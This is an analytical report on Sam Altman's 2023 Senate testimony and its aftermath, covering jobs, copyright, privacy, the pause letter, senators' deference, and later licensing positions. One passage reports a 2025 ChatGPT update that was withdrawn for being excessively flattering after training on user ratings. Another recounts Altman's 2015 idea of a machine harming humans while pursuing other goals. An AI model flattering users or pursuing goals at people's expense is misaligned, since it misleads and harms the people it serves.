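Blumenthal told Altman that AI's effect on jobs was his biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked whether Altman shared that concern. Altman expected a significant impact but said it was very hard to predict what form it would take. He called GPT-4 a tool, "not a creature", and said it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He said it would automate some jobs entirely but also create much better ones.

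The distinction between tasks and jobs is useful but less reassuring than it sounds. If a model takes over 30 per cent of the hours worked by ten people in an office, it has not replaced anybody's whole job, but the office needs fewer people to do the same work.

10 × (1 − 0.30) = 7 workers

For all ten to keep their old hours, demand for the office's work would have to rise to 10 ÷ 7 of its previous level, an increase of about 43 per cent. This may happen if the work becomes cheaper. Otherwise three people would need other work, which Altman was confident they would find. The difference between automating jobs and eliminating them also matters when reading the large forecasts of the time. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could eventually automate as many as 300 million full-time jobs "in some way".

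Altman said that softening AI's impact on jobs would take "mostly action by government", but did not suggest any. Montgomery was more specific about retraining, citing IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. She gave her own job as an example of one that had not existed when she joined the company. Hawley later said that IBM was potentially laying off 7,800 people because of AI, but he moved straight to another subject, so she did not respond.

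Marcus disagreed with Altman's reading of history. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but "past performance history is not a guarantee of the future". He thought artificial general intelligence would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, but that nobody knew whether this would take 10 years or 100. Altman granted that very powerful systems would change the situation, but he was "just more optimistic" that people would find new things to do.

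In private, Altman apparently expected a much larger upheaval in jobs. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan said at a hearing in May 2025 that Altman had told him AI could eliminate up to 70 per cent of jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Grills OpenAI CEO*. The following month, Altman wrote publicly that "whole classes of jobs" would go, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*. This is consistent with his 2023 answer, since he could still expect better jobs to follow, but senators might have asked different questions if they had heard the 70 per cent figure.

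### Copyright

Blackburn represents Tennessee, the home of country music. The weekend before the hearing, she asked an AI tool for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks, and it gave her what she called a different version of "Simple Man". She took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained on his songs, and mentioned Jukebox, its experimental music model.

Her test could not show much by itself, because copyright protects particular words and music, not a singer's style, and she did not compare the new lyrics with any existing ones. But her questions about who would own such a song and how the artist would get paid did not depend on the test. Altman said that creators deserved control over their work and should benefit from the technology, and that OpenAI was still asking artists what they wanted. She suggested a model like SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital plays, but he had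 not heard of it.

Then Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train on artists' copyrighted works, or use their voices and likenesses, without their consent. Altman replied that Jukebox was a research release, not a product. Blackburn brought up Napster, the file-sharing service that had cost musicians a lot of money, and Altman said he understood. He never made the commitment or said who would own the song.

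In his written answers to Tillis, Altman said that, as a matter of public policy, OpenAI did not believe that "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted", but that it was willing to offer creators a way to opt out. Website owners could already block Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI used for training. Blocking it does little for a songwriter, who does not control every site that posts the lyrics. Tillis had also asked about works that OpenAI had already used, and Altman did not address them. "There is no unbaking that bread," the journalist Will Oremus said of those works in On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*.

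Marcus wanted developers to use copyrighted work only if its owner opted in, and to buy a license for whatever they trained on. After perhaps three years, any system that could not identify the sources of its output and pay their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. This requirement would have been very hard for language models to meet, because training blends the influence of a huge number of works into the same set of numbers. Marcus acknowledged that tracing output to its sources was not yet possible, and hoped a deadline would push developers to invent a way to do it.

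Altman compared training to moving abroad and picking up the language. He wrote to Blumenthal that a model learns vocabulary, grammar and some logic, and is not designed to repeat or store the text it is trained on. A model can still memorise passages even if it isn't designed to, as Marcus had pointed out when he discussed test scores. OpenAI also paid for some of its training material, including under a partnership with the image library Shutterstock, so licensing was practical at least where one company held the rights to a large collection.

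Klobuchar asked about local newspapers. She cited a Northwestern University prediction that a third of US newspapers would have disappeared in the two decades to 2025, and said newspapers needed to be paid for their content and "not have it stolen". Altman said he hoped his tools would help news organisations, and noted that GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, which made it a poor source of recent news. He did not say whether OpenAI would pay for the articles it had trained on. Marcus added that bots were already running about 50 news websites, which would compete with newspapers for readers.

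The law remains unsettled. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

### Privacy

After Altman agreed that a national privacy law would be good, Ossoff asked what should be in it. Altman said this was far outside his expertise, but Ossoff insisted. Altman then said that people should, at a minimum, be able to delete their data easily and keep companies from training AI on it.

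Ossoff asked how that would work for personal information that AI companies scrape from the open web. Altman said he had meant "something a little bit different", the questions and other material people type into ChatGPT. He gave Blumenthal more detail later.

| Data | What Altman said about it |
|---|---|
| Sent by business customers through OpenAI's programming interface | OpenAI does not train on it, and keeps it for 30 days to check for misuse |
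| Typed into ChatGPT | Users can opt out of training and delete their history or account |
| Personal information on the public web | There should be more ways to get it taken down |

Blackburn had congratulated Altman on a decision not to train on consumer data. But his answer to Blumenthal showed that ChatGPT users had to opt out to keep their data from being used for training.

Altman's answer on web data left a bigger gap, because he did not say whether people should be able to keep public pages that mention them out of training. A person named in an old news story or a forum may never have used ChatGPT, and so may have no account settings to change. Altman told Ossoff that even if OpenAI did not train on a public page, a model that could browse the web would be able to find and link to it. That is true, but the page's owner can correct or remove it, and doing so does not change a model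 that has already trained on it. Montgomery came closer to an answer when she told Blumenthal that IBM filtered personal information out of the public data it used.

Ossoff also asked about a hypothetical case in which police seek a search warrant because a model has predicted what someone will do. Altman said that AI should not replace human judgement and that nobody should be prosecuted based on an AI system's output. He did not say whether a prediction should be enough for a search warrant, which comes well before prosecution and requires less evidence.

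The United States still had no general privacy law in 2026, when the IAPP reported that a House Republican proposal was stuck in committee.

### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal began his question to Altman about jobs by quoting Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was.

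Altman did not have jobs in mind. The sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 post on his blog that does not mention employment. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain threat than machine intelligence but was unlikely to kill everyone. A machine might wipe people out without hating them, he wrote, because it was pursuing some other goal that required the resources they were using. He compared this to people washing their hands, which they do without ill will towards bacteria.

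At the hearing, Altman did not dispute Blumenthal's interpretation and talked about employment. After Montgomery and Marcus had also answered, Marcus said that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Hawley.

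This exchange is the main reason commentators thought the senators had passed over extinction. The Japan Times (2023) contrasted Blumenthal's concrete nightmare with Altman's vaguer, more frightening one, and said senators seemed to accept Altman's view that jobs would get better. Altman had been blunter in an interview earlier that year, when, according to The Decoder, he called human extinction the worst case. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He evidently still held the view Blumenthal had quoted, and a follow-up question might have led him to say so under oath.

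Extinction came up once more, when Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to "kill all of us". He was setting up a question about regulation and did not ask how likely this was or how it might happen. Graham used his last minute to ask whether a drone could select its own target. Altman said "we shouldn't allow that", then answered "Sure" when Graham asked if it was possible.

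Oremus made the opposite complaint, telling On the Media that the hearing had concentrated on speculative harms and neglected what happens when companies hand decisions to unreliable systems today. There is little support for this in the official record, where senators asked mostly about things that existing models could already do. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), a summary from the next day, lists disinformation, bias, privacy and job losses without mentioning extinction. Oremus was more accurate about the headlines, which covered Altman's warnings more than the data his models used.

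Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", although he did not think the technology had got that far. He was more concerned about medical and psychiatric advice, and about models that could order equipment or chemicals over the internet. Altman thought it appropriate to have spent most of the hearing on current risks, but wanted time for later ones too. Blumenthal agreed that the later risks might be closer than many people appreciated, but asked nothing further about them.

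### The six-month pause

In his second turn, Hawley asked about the open letter calling for a pause, which he described as a moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed it, said this was not quite correct. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said explicitly that other AI development could continue. It called for a pause that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them.

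OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used to create them grew. The letter also cited this statement and responded, "We agree. That point is now."

Marcus told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and that the moratorium should be on deployment instead. He later told Booker that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem and get more work done on trustworthy AI.

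Altman said the open letter calling for a six-month pause framed the issue wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He wanted developers to stop when a model failed a safety standard or did something they did not understand, rather than for a fixed period. He was not sure what developers would do after a six-month pause, and asked whether they would pause for another six.

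His objection was a good one, and the organisers had partly conceded it in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that the safety work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build political will. But Altman's answer also suggests that a pause would have been little sacrifice for OpenAI, since it did not intend to train GPT-5 during that time. The letter would also have required OpenAI to let others verify that it had paused, and would have bound its competitors too. The organisers believed that companies might privately welcome this, because none of them could risk stopping alone.

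Montgomery preferred to prioritise ethics and safety without stopping development. Hawley asked whether a pause would help with that, and she said she was not sure how practical a pause would be.

Blumenthal was more worried about other countries. "The world won't wait," he said, and compared a complete stop to sticking one's head in the sand. The organisers had an answer to this too, though nobody at the hearing mentioned it. They argued that only a handful of companies were training models of this size and that six months was too short for foreign rivals to catch up. That is plausible for a single six-month pause, but much less convincing if the pause has to last until the safety rules are ready.

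Booker did not think a pause was worth much discussion. "Nobody's pausing," he said, because no institution existed that could enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic. Congress could have created such an institution, and several senators had spent the morning discussing an agency with power over AI companies, but none of them suggested letting it order a pause.

Booker's prediction was right. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures but had not stopped anyone, The Guardian (2023) reported. Max Tegmark, its organiser, said he had never expected it to, and blamed a "race to the bottom" that executives could not leave on their own. In September 2025 the institute published a more demanding statement, which has since drawn more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus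 that developers can do it safely.

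## How deferential the senators were, and what they left untested

When Hawley asked about a pause, Altman said OpenAI might one day find something it did not understand and have to stop, "but we don't see that yet". Hawley asked, "You don't see what yet?" and whether Altman was comfortable with everything the existing technology might do. Altman said he meant that OpenAI had seen no reason not to train its next model. Few other senators pressed him to explain his wording. They mostly thanked him and accepted statements about his company that another question or two would have tested.

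### A friendly room

Durbin called the hearing historic. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said he could not recall large companies that "come before us and plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed for his own industry. After hearing about Altman's pay, Kennedy told him he needed "a lawyer or an agent".

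Booker called Altman "Sam", though he used titles for the other two witnesses. He said Altman had struck him as "a bit of a unicorn" when they first sat down together, and he called Altman's values "so compelling". He asked why OpenAI was a nonprofit, then interrupted the answer to say "I think that's all good" and that he hoped more of it would get on the record.

Blumenthal said many industry witnesses claimed to favour rules, "but not those rules", and turned out to dislike every rule. But he sensed a willingness in these witnesses that was "genuine and authentic", and he based this partly on private conversations. When he mentioned having talked to Altman privately, Altman said, "You know how much I care," and Blumenthal agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely".

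Senators often meet witnesses before a hearing, and Blumenthal, the chairman, thanked both Altman and Montgomery for doing so. These meetings can lead to better questions, but here Blumenthal used them to vouch publicly for a witness's character, on grounds that nobody outside the meetings could check.

The dinner the night before is weaker evidence of influence on the hearing. The Express Tribune reported in advance that it was for members of the House of Representatives and that the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-hosting it. CNBC put attendance at about 60. House members would not question Altman the next morning, so the dinner shows how hard he was working in Washington but does little to explain why the senators were polite.

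### Questions with an edge

Ossoff gave the clearest warning. He said companies that depend on screen time had repeatedly designed their products to hold everyone's attention, including children's, with "perverse results in many cases". He advised Altman to "get way ahead of this issue" and said that otherwise he, Blumenthal, Hawley and others would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Altman replied, "We couldn't agree more."

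When Altman predicted a bright future for artists, Blackburn kept asking how they would be paid, but she never got the commitment she wanted on copyright. Hawley threatened lawsuits. Coons interrupted Altman's explanation of why OpenAI released its models gradually and told him to answer the question. Even Booker doubted Altman's claim that OpenAI was democratising technology, because so few companies could afford to build the models.

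The senators were toughest on Montgomery. Graham pressed her for resisting an agency, and Kennedy, who found her answers vague, asked her a string of short questions, including "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?" Altman's plan for an agency had at least as many gaps, but Kennedy did not press him on them.

### Zuckerberg and Chew

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had a much rougher time in the Senate on 10 April 2018. The previous month, news had broken that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on what Facebook estimated could be 87 million users. Zuckerberg was the only witness, and 44 senators from two committees each had five minutes to question him.

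Several of the senators who questioned Altman had earlier questioned Mark Zuckerberg. Durbin asked Zuckerberg which hotel he had stayed in the night before, and used his refusal to answer to make a point about privacy. Blumenthal said he had seen Facebook's apology tours before. Kennedy told Zuckerberg that his user agreement "sucks". These senators were willing to be rude to a chief executive, so a gentler panel does not explain Altman's reception.

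The senators who questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 were tougher, but not always better informed. The best-remembered moment of that hearing came when Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could survive without charging its users, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Some of Altman's questioners were better prepared. Coons asked about constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written set of principles, and Ossoff wanted a legal definition of the models that would need a license.

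Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok, testified to a House committee on 23 March 2023, less than eight weeks before Altman. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, told him at the start that his platform should be banned. Members of both parties interrupted him and demanded yes-or-no answers for much of the roughly five-hour hearing. This comparison is less useful because Chew faced a different chamber and TikTok had a Chinese owner, which gave members a national security complaint that did not apply to OpenAI.

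### Why Altman had an easier time

The most obvious explanation for the senators' deference is that Altman agreed with them. Most of them wanted rules for AI, and he proposed some. Graham's questioning supports this, since in a single turn he was friendly to the two witnesses who wanted an agency and impatient with the one who did not.

At his next appearance, in May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that regulation should not slow American companies down, nearly the opposite of his emphasis in 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, again found the lawmakers largely "friendly and deferential", in contrast to the grilling other technology executives had received. But Altman was again telling his hosts something they wanted to hear, since Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, also wanted light regulation. The similar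 reception therefore does not show that his message did not matter.

Senators also mentioned no OpenAI scandal like Cambridge Analytica, though two recent events would each have given them a concrete question about privacy or children. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, citing the leak and the lack of any age check. OpenAI restored the service in Italy less than three weeks before the hearing.

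Senators have since asked sharper questions when responding to a specific incident. In September 2026, members of both parties demanded information from OpenAI about a breach of the AI start-up Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

The senators' unfamiliarity with the technology is a weaker explanation for their deference, because they did not need to understand language models to ask who owned OpenAI or what its contracts with Microsoft said. Still, Hawley said his questions were an attempt to "get my head around" what language models could do, and it is hard to cross-examine witnesses while also learning the subject from them.

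Altman was also a skilful witness. He conceded dangers before anyone could accuse him of hiding them, and he cited a lack of expertise on lawsuits, warfare and privacy law, though Ossoff still pressed him on privacy. The senators were probably deferential mainly because he and they agreed and there was no known scandal, and his skill helped him use both to his advantage.

### Lobbying or fact-finding

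Critics saw the hearing as successful lobbying by a company that wanted rules it could accept. Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity at the time but later became one of these critics. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asked whether readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Aronoff (2026) made a different criticism in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*. She argued that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. She was writing three years after the hearing, but the exchange about how deeply Altman cared fits her description well. Her objection also applies to critics who dwell on his honesty.

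Blumenthal's test of a company's good faith was whether it would still support rules once they became specific. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that by June 2026 Altman was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approval of models before release.

The senators praised the hearing warmly. Booker called it "one of the best hearings I've had this Congress", and Welch said he had enjoyed every minute. They had a reasonable case, since a witness who feels welcome may talk more freely, and the hearing put Altman on record under oath about licensing, liability and advertising. Kennedy's joking question about pay drew an answer that an opposing lawyer used against Altman in court three years later, but the lawyer, not Kennedy, asked the follow-up question.

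### What Altman assured them

Altman's assurances about his company have fared differently. The table separates what was true in May 2023 from what was true by late 2026.

| Subject | Words at the hearing | In May 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | "I have no equity in OpenAI" | True of direct shares, but omitted an indirect interest | Still true of direct shares when last reported, in May |
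| Control | "We are governed by a nonprofit" | True | True in law, with Altman leading both bodies |
| Profit caps | "you've even capped the VC people" (Booker) | Apparently true | No longer true |
| Advertising | "we don't have an ad-based business model" | True | OpenAI shows ads to some users |
| Use | "We're not trying to get them to use it more" | Untested | Contradicted by a reported growth target |
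| Children | "what we try to do is just design a safe product" | Untested | Disputed in court |

### Equity

The part of Altman's answer to Kennedy about his pay holds up. OpenAI's tax filing lists his 2023 salary as about $76,000, which is small for a chief executive. When OpenAI was planning to restructure in 2024, he told employees there were no plans to give him a "giant equity" stake, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

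In May 2026 Altman confirmed the indirect interest in OpenAI that Marcus had complained about, which he held through a Y Combinator fund. He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused him of abandoning its charitable mission (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not told the Senate about the interest. According to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, Altman replied that people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

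AIChief called Altman's Senate answer "technically accurate", while Tech Brew wrote that he had denied having a stake when "it now appears, he did". AIChief is right about the wording, because an investor in a fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. But Kennedy had asked about money, and Altman stood to gain if the fund's OpenAI shares rose in value, so his answer left a misleading impression.

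OpenAI acknowledged the Y Combinator interest on its website, but a second interest was not public. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* reported that Altman had also held some OpenAI equity through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and had since sold it. If he still held it in May 2023, he left two interests out of his testimony.

His stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI are probably more important. A document shown in court listed nine such companies, and his holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest reported stake was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion.

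Those are 2025 values, but the conflict of interest was already visible when Kennedy asked his question. Altman had become Helion's chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into the company in 2021, GeekWire reported. Six days before the hearing, Helion announced a deal to supply electricity to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. A senator could have learned about this by asking Altman about his other investments.

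The House Oversight Committee (2026) did ask Altman about conflicts of interest, in a letter on 8 May 2026 that requested OpenAI's policies on them going back to 2015. The letter cited reports that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, which would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Four days later, Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

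### The nonprofit and the profit caps

The statement that a nonprofit governed OpenAI was legally correct. In June 2023, Altman said publicly that its board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him that November.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Fortune (2026) reported. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then chief scientist, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

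Altman returned within five days of being removed. Sutskever testified that he had supported the return to keep the company from being destroyed. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, said that most employees had intended to leave with Altman and that OpenAI would not have survived. Altman's conditions for returning included the old board's departure. The nonprofit had the power Altman had described, but could not use it without risking the company. Booker had asked only why OpenAI was a nonprofit, not whether the board could control its chief executive.

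Toner and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 17 September 2024. Saunders said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said OpenAI had put fast deployment ahead of rigour. In May 2023, Altman had assured the senators that OpenAI worked to build safety into its systems "at all levels". The senators might have heard a different view then if they had also invited someone who had worked at OpenAI but did not speak for it.

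The cap that Booker praised limited OpenAI's first investors to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to Daily Journal, Musk had complained to Altman that Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the caps and was a "bait and switch". But in 2023 OpenAI's website still described Microsoft's profits as capped, so Booker was probably right at the time.

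The profit caps ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Such a company may weigh a social mission against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) described the foundation as owning the business, but it holds a minority stake and controls the company through its right to appoint and remove directors.

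Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In an invented example, the old caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion of value.

| Total value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

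The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 trillion and worse above it. The caps were meant for the case in which AI made OpenAI extremely rich, and in that case much less money would now go to the public mission.

Altman's role also weakens the claim of nonprofit control, because he leads both the foundation and the company it oversees. Asked in court whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line, he said he had "no present intent of doing so". Molo also pointed out that the nonprofit for a long time had no full-time employees. Altman said its wealth was in shares it could not easily sell, and that it had been unable to make grants until recently.

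Altman wrote in his 2025 statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listed company with uncapped shares would be much closer to a normal company than the one Booker praised.

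### Advertising

Altman told both Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI did not depend on advertising. Only Booker asked whether that might change, and Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." He preferred subscriptions, but thought there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "there's no other model that works".

In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said ads would not affect the chatbot's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. This is close to the exception Altman had described to Booker, so he did not break a promise.

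Altman's answer to Hawley about the war for attention was less reassuring than it sounded, because Microsoft was already experimenting with ads in Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Marcus came close to making this point when he said that OpenAI was "working for Microsoft" and that he did not know what Microsoft had in mind.

### Getting people to use it less

Altman went further with Hawley, saying OpenAI would "love it if they'd use it less" because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. He told Ossoff that OpenAI tried to design systems that "do not maximize for engagement". Only the second reason is supposed to hold after OpenAI buys enough chips.

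The incentive also depends on whether a user pays a subscription or sees ads. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI spends 2 cents answering each message, charges subscribers $20 a month, and earns 3 cents from ads on each message a free user sends.

| Messages a month | Profit from the subscriber | Profit from the free user |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $20 − $6 = $14 | $9 − $6 = $3 |
| 600 | $20 − $12 = $8 | $18 − $12 = $6 |

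Heavy use costs OpenAI money when users pay a flat subscription, but earns it money when advertisers pay. Altman's assurance to Hawley that OpenAI was not trying to get people to use its product more therefore rested partly on the subscription model, which he declined to promise Booker he would keep. Developers who built on OpenAI's models already paid according to how much they used them, so the company earned more when they used them more. Even a subscription business has some reason to encourage a habit, since people who seldom use a service tend to cancel it.

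In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. That August, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent in ChatGPT. But The New York Times reported in November that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

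The target of getting more people to return each day is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI was "not trying to get them to use it more", although a company can want more daily users without wanting them to stay longer. The target does not show that his statement was false in 2023, when OpenAI was short of chips. Senators could have asked which measures of use the company tracked and whether employees' bonuses depended on them.

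### Children

Altman told Ossoff that because children got around the age rules, OpenAI left out some things it would have allowed in a product used only by adults. The principle was sensible, but Ossoff did not ask how many younger users ChatGPT had or how OpenAI had tested it with them.

A statement about what a company tries to do is hard to call false. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths claim more specifically that the chatbots' design was dangerous. Ossoff's warning about the subcommittee's members proved accurate in September 2025, when Hawley chaired a hearing of another Judiciary subcommittee at which Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified about their sons.

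OpenAI has since moved away from the single cautious product Altman described. It introduced parental controls later that month and began estimating users' ages to treat teenagers differently. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica to verified adults, but OpenAI then postponed the plan. Separate settings may protect children better than one set of rules for everyone, if the age estimates are good. But Ossoff had advised Altman to address the problem early, and OpenAI introduced the parental controls 28 months later, after Raine's parents had sued.

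## What became of the licensing proposal

At the hearing, Altman mainly asked the government to license the most capable AI models, but Congress never created a licensing system. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of approval before release would be disastrous. In June 2026, the Trump administration began to control who could use new American models, including OpenAI's, even though no licensing law existed.

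### The senators' framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law that drew substantially on the hearing. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, which Altman had wanted to exempt, and developers of models for risky uses such as facial recognition. It could also audit companies that applied for a licence. People could sue over harm, and Congress would make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI companies. The senators also wanted conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, a safeguard against regulatory capture that none of the witnesses had suggested in May. No licensing statute followed. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would have required developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release, but Congress had not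 passed it by December 2026.

### OpenAI's positions after the hearing

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described a more ambitious scheme in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They thought that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would eventually need oversight from an international authority like the IAEA, which could inspect systems, require audits and limit how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

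Below the threshold, the three founders wanted no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Quartz noted that it was unclear which models this would exempt. The threshold had apparently risen since the hearing. Altman had told Hirono that licenses were for models approaching AGI, but the post was about systems well beyond it. The founders also thought that existing models were about as risky as other internet technologies and that society's likely ways of dealing with them seemed appropriate. The week before, Altman had told Klobuchar that AI was not social media and needed a different response.

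Critics also accused OpenAI of asking for rules in public while resisting them in private, and their main evidence came from Europe. In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked EU officials to soften the AI Act. In the most important paper, from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Montgomery later told the senators something close to this about AI in general. The paper was written eight months before the hearing, so it cannot show that Altman changed his mind after testifying. But on 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

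In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year, but not to get a license. In a letter of 21 August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security.

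Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Former OpenAI employees William Saunders, who later testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee, and Daniel Kokotajlo recalled Altman's calls for regulation and wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Although OpenAI could fairly say that Altman had asked for federal rules, not state ones, the bill demanded less of developers than he had proposed to Congress, and no federal equivalent was close to passing.

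On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for federal AI policy. It now wanted a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, and relief from the many state AI bills. Its main reason was competition with China, where the start-up DeepSeek had recently released a model close to the best American ones.

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed process of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The premise was wrong, since developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The Washington Post headed its report *AI execs used to beg for regulation. Not anymore.*

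### How far Altman reversed himself

Altman's answer to Cruz is hard to reconcile with what he told Kennedy in 2023. Together, the licenses and release tests he proposed then amount to prior approval. Cruz did ask only about a heavy-handed version, and Altman told the committee he would accept a single, light-touch federal framework. But licensing achieves little unless the agency can refuse a license, which goes beyond light-touch regulation.

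The best defence of Altman's consistency is that he had only ever wanted licenses for future models, and in 2025 he may have thought those had not arrived. This became harder to argue in June 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. Altman's written answers of 2023 had proposed licensing for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the largest version, as the company's strongest model yet and its most capable for cybersecurity.

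OpenAI also reported that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. In tests on web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. Whether Altman's proposal would have covered Sol, OpenAI's newest model, therefore depends on the definition he left open in 2023. Sol would probably have needed a license under his written answers, but not under a capability threshold set at OpenAI's own highest level.

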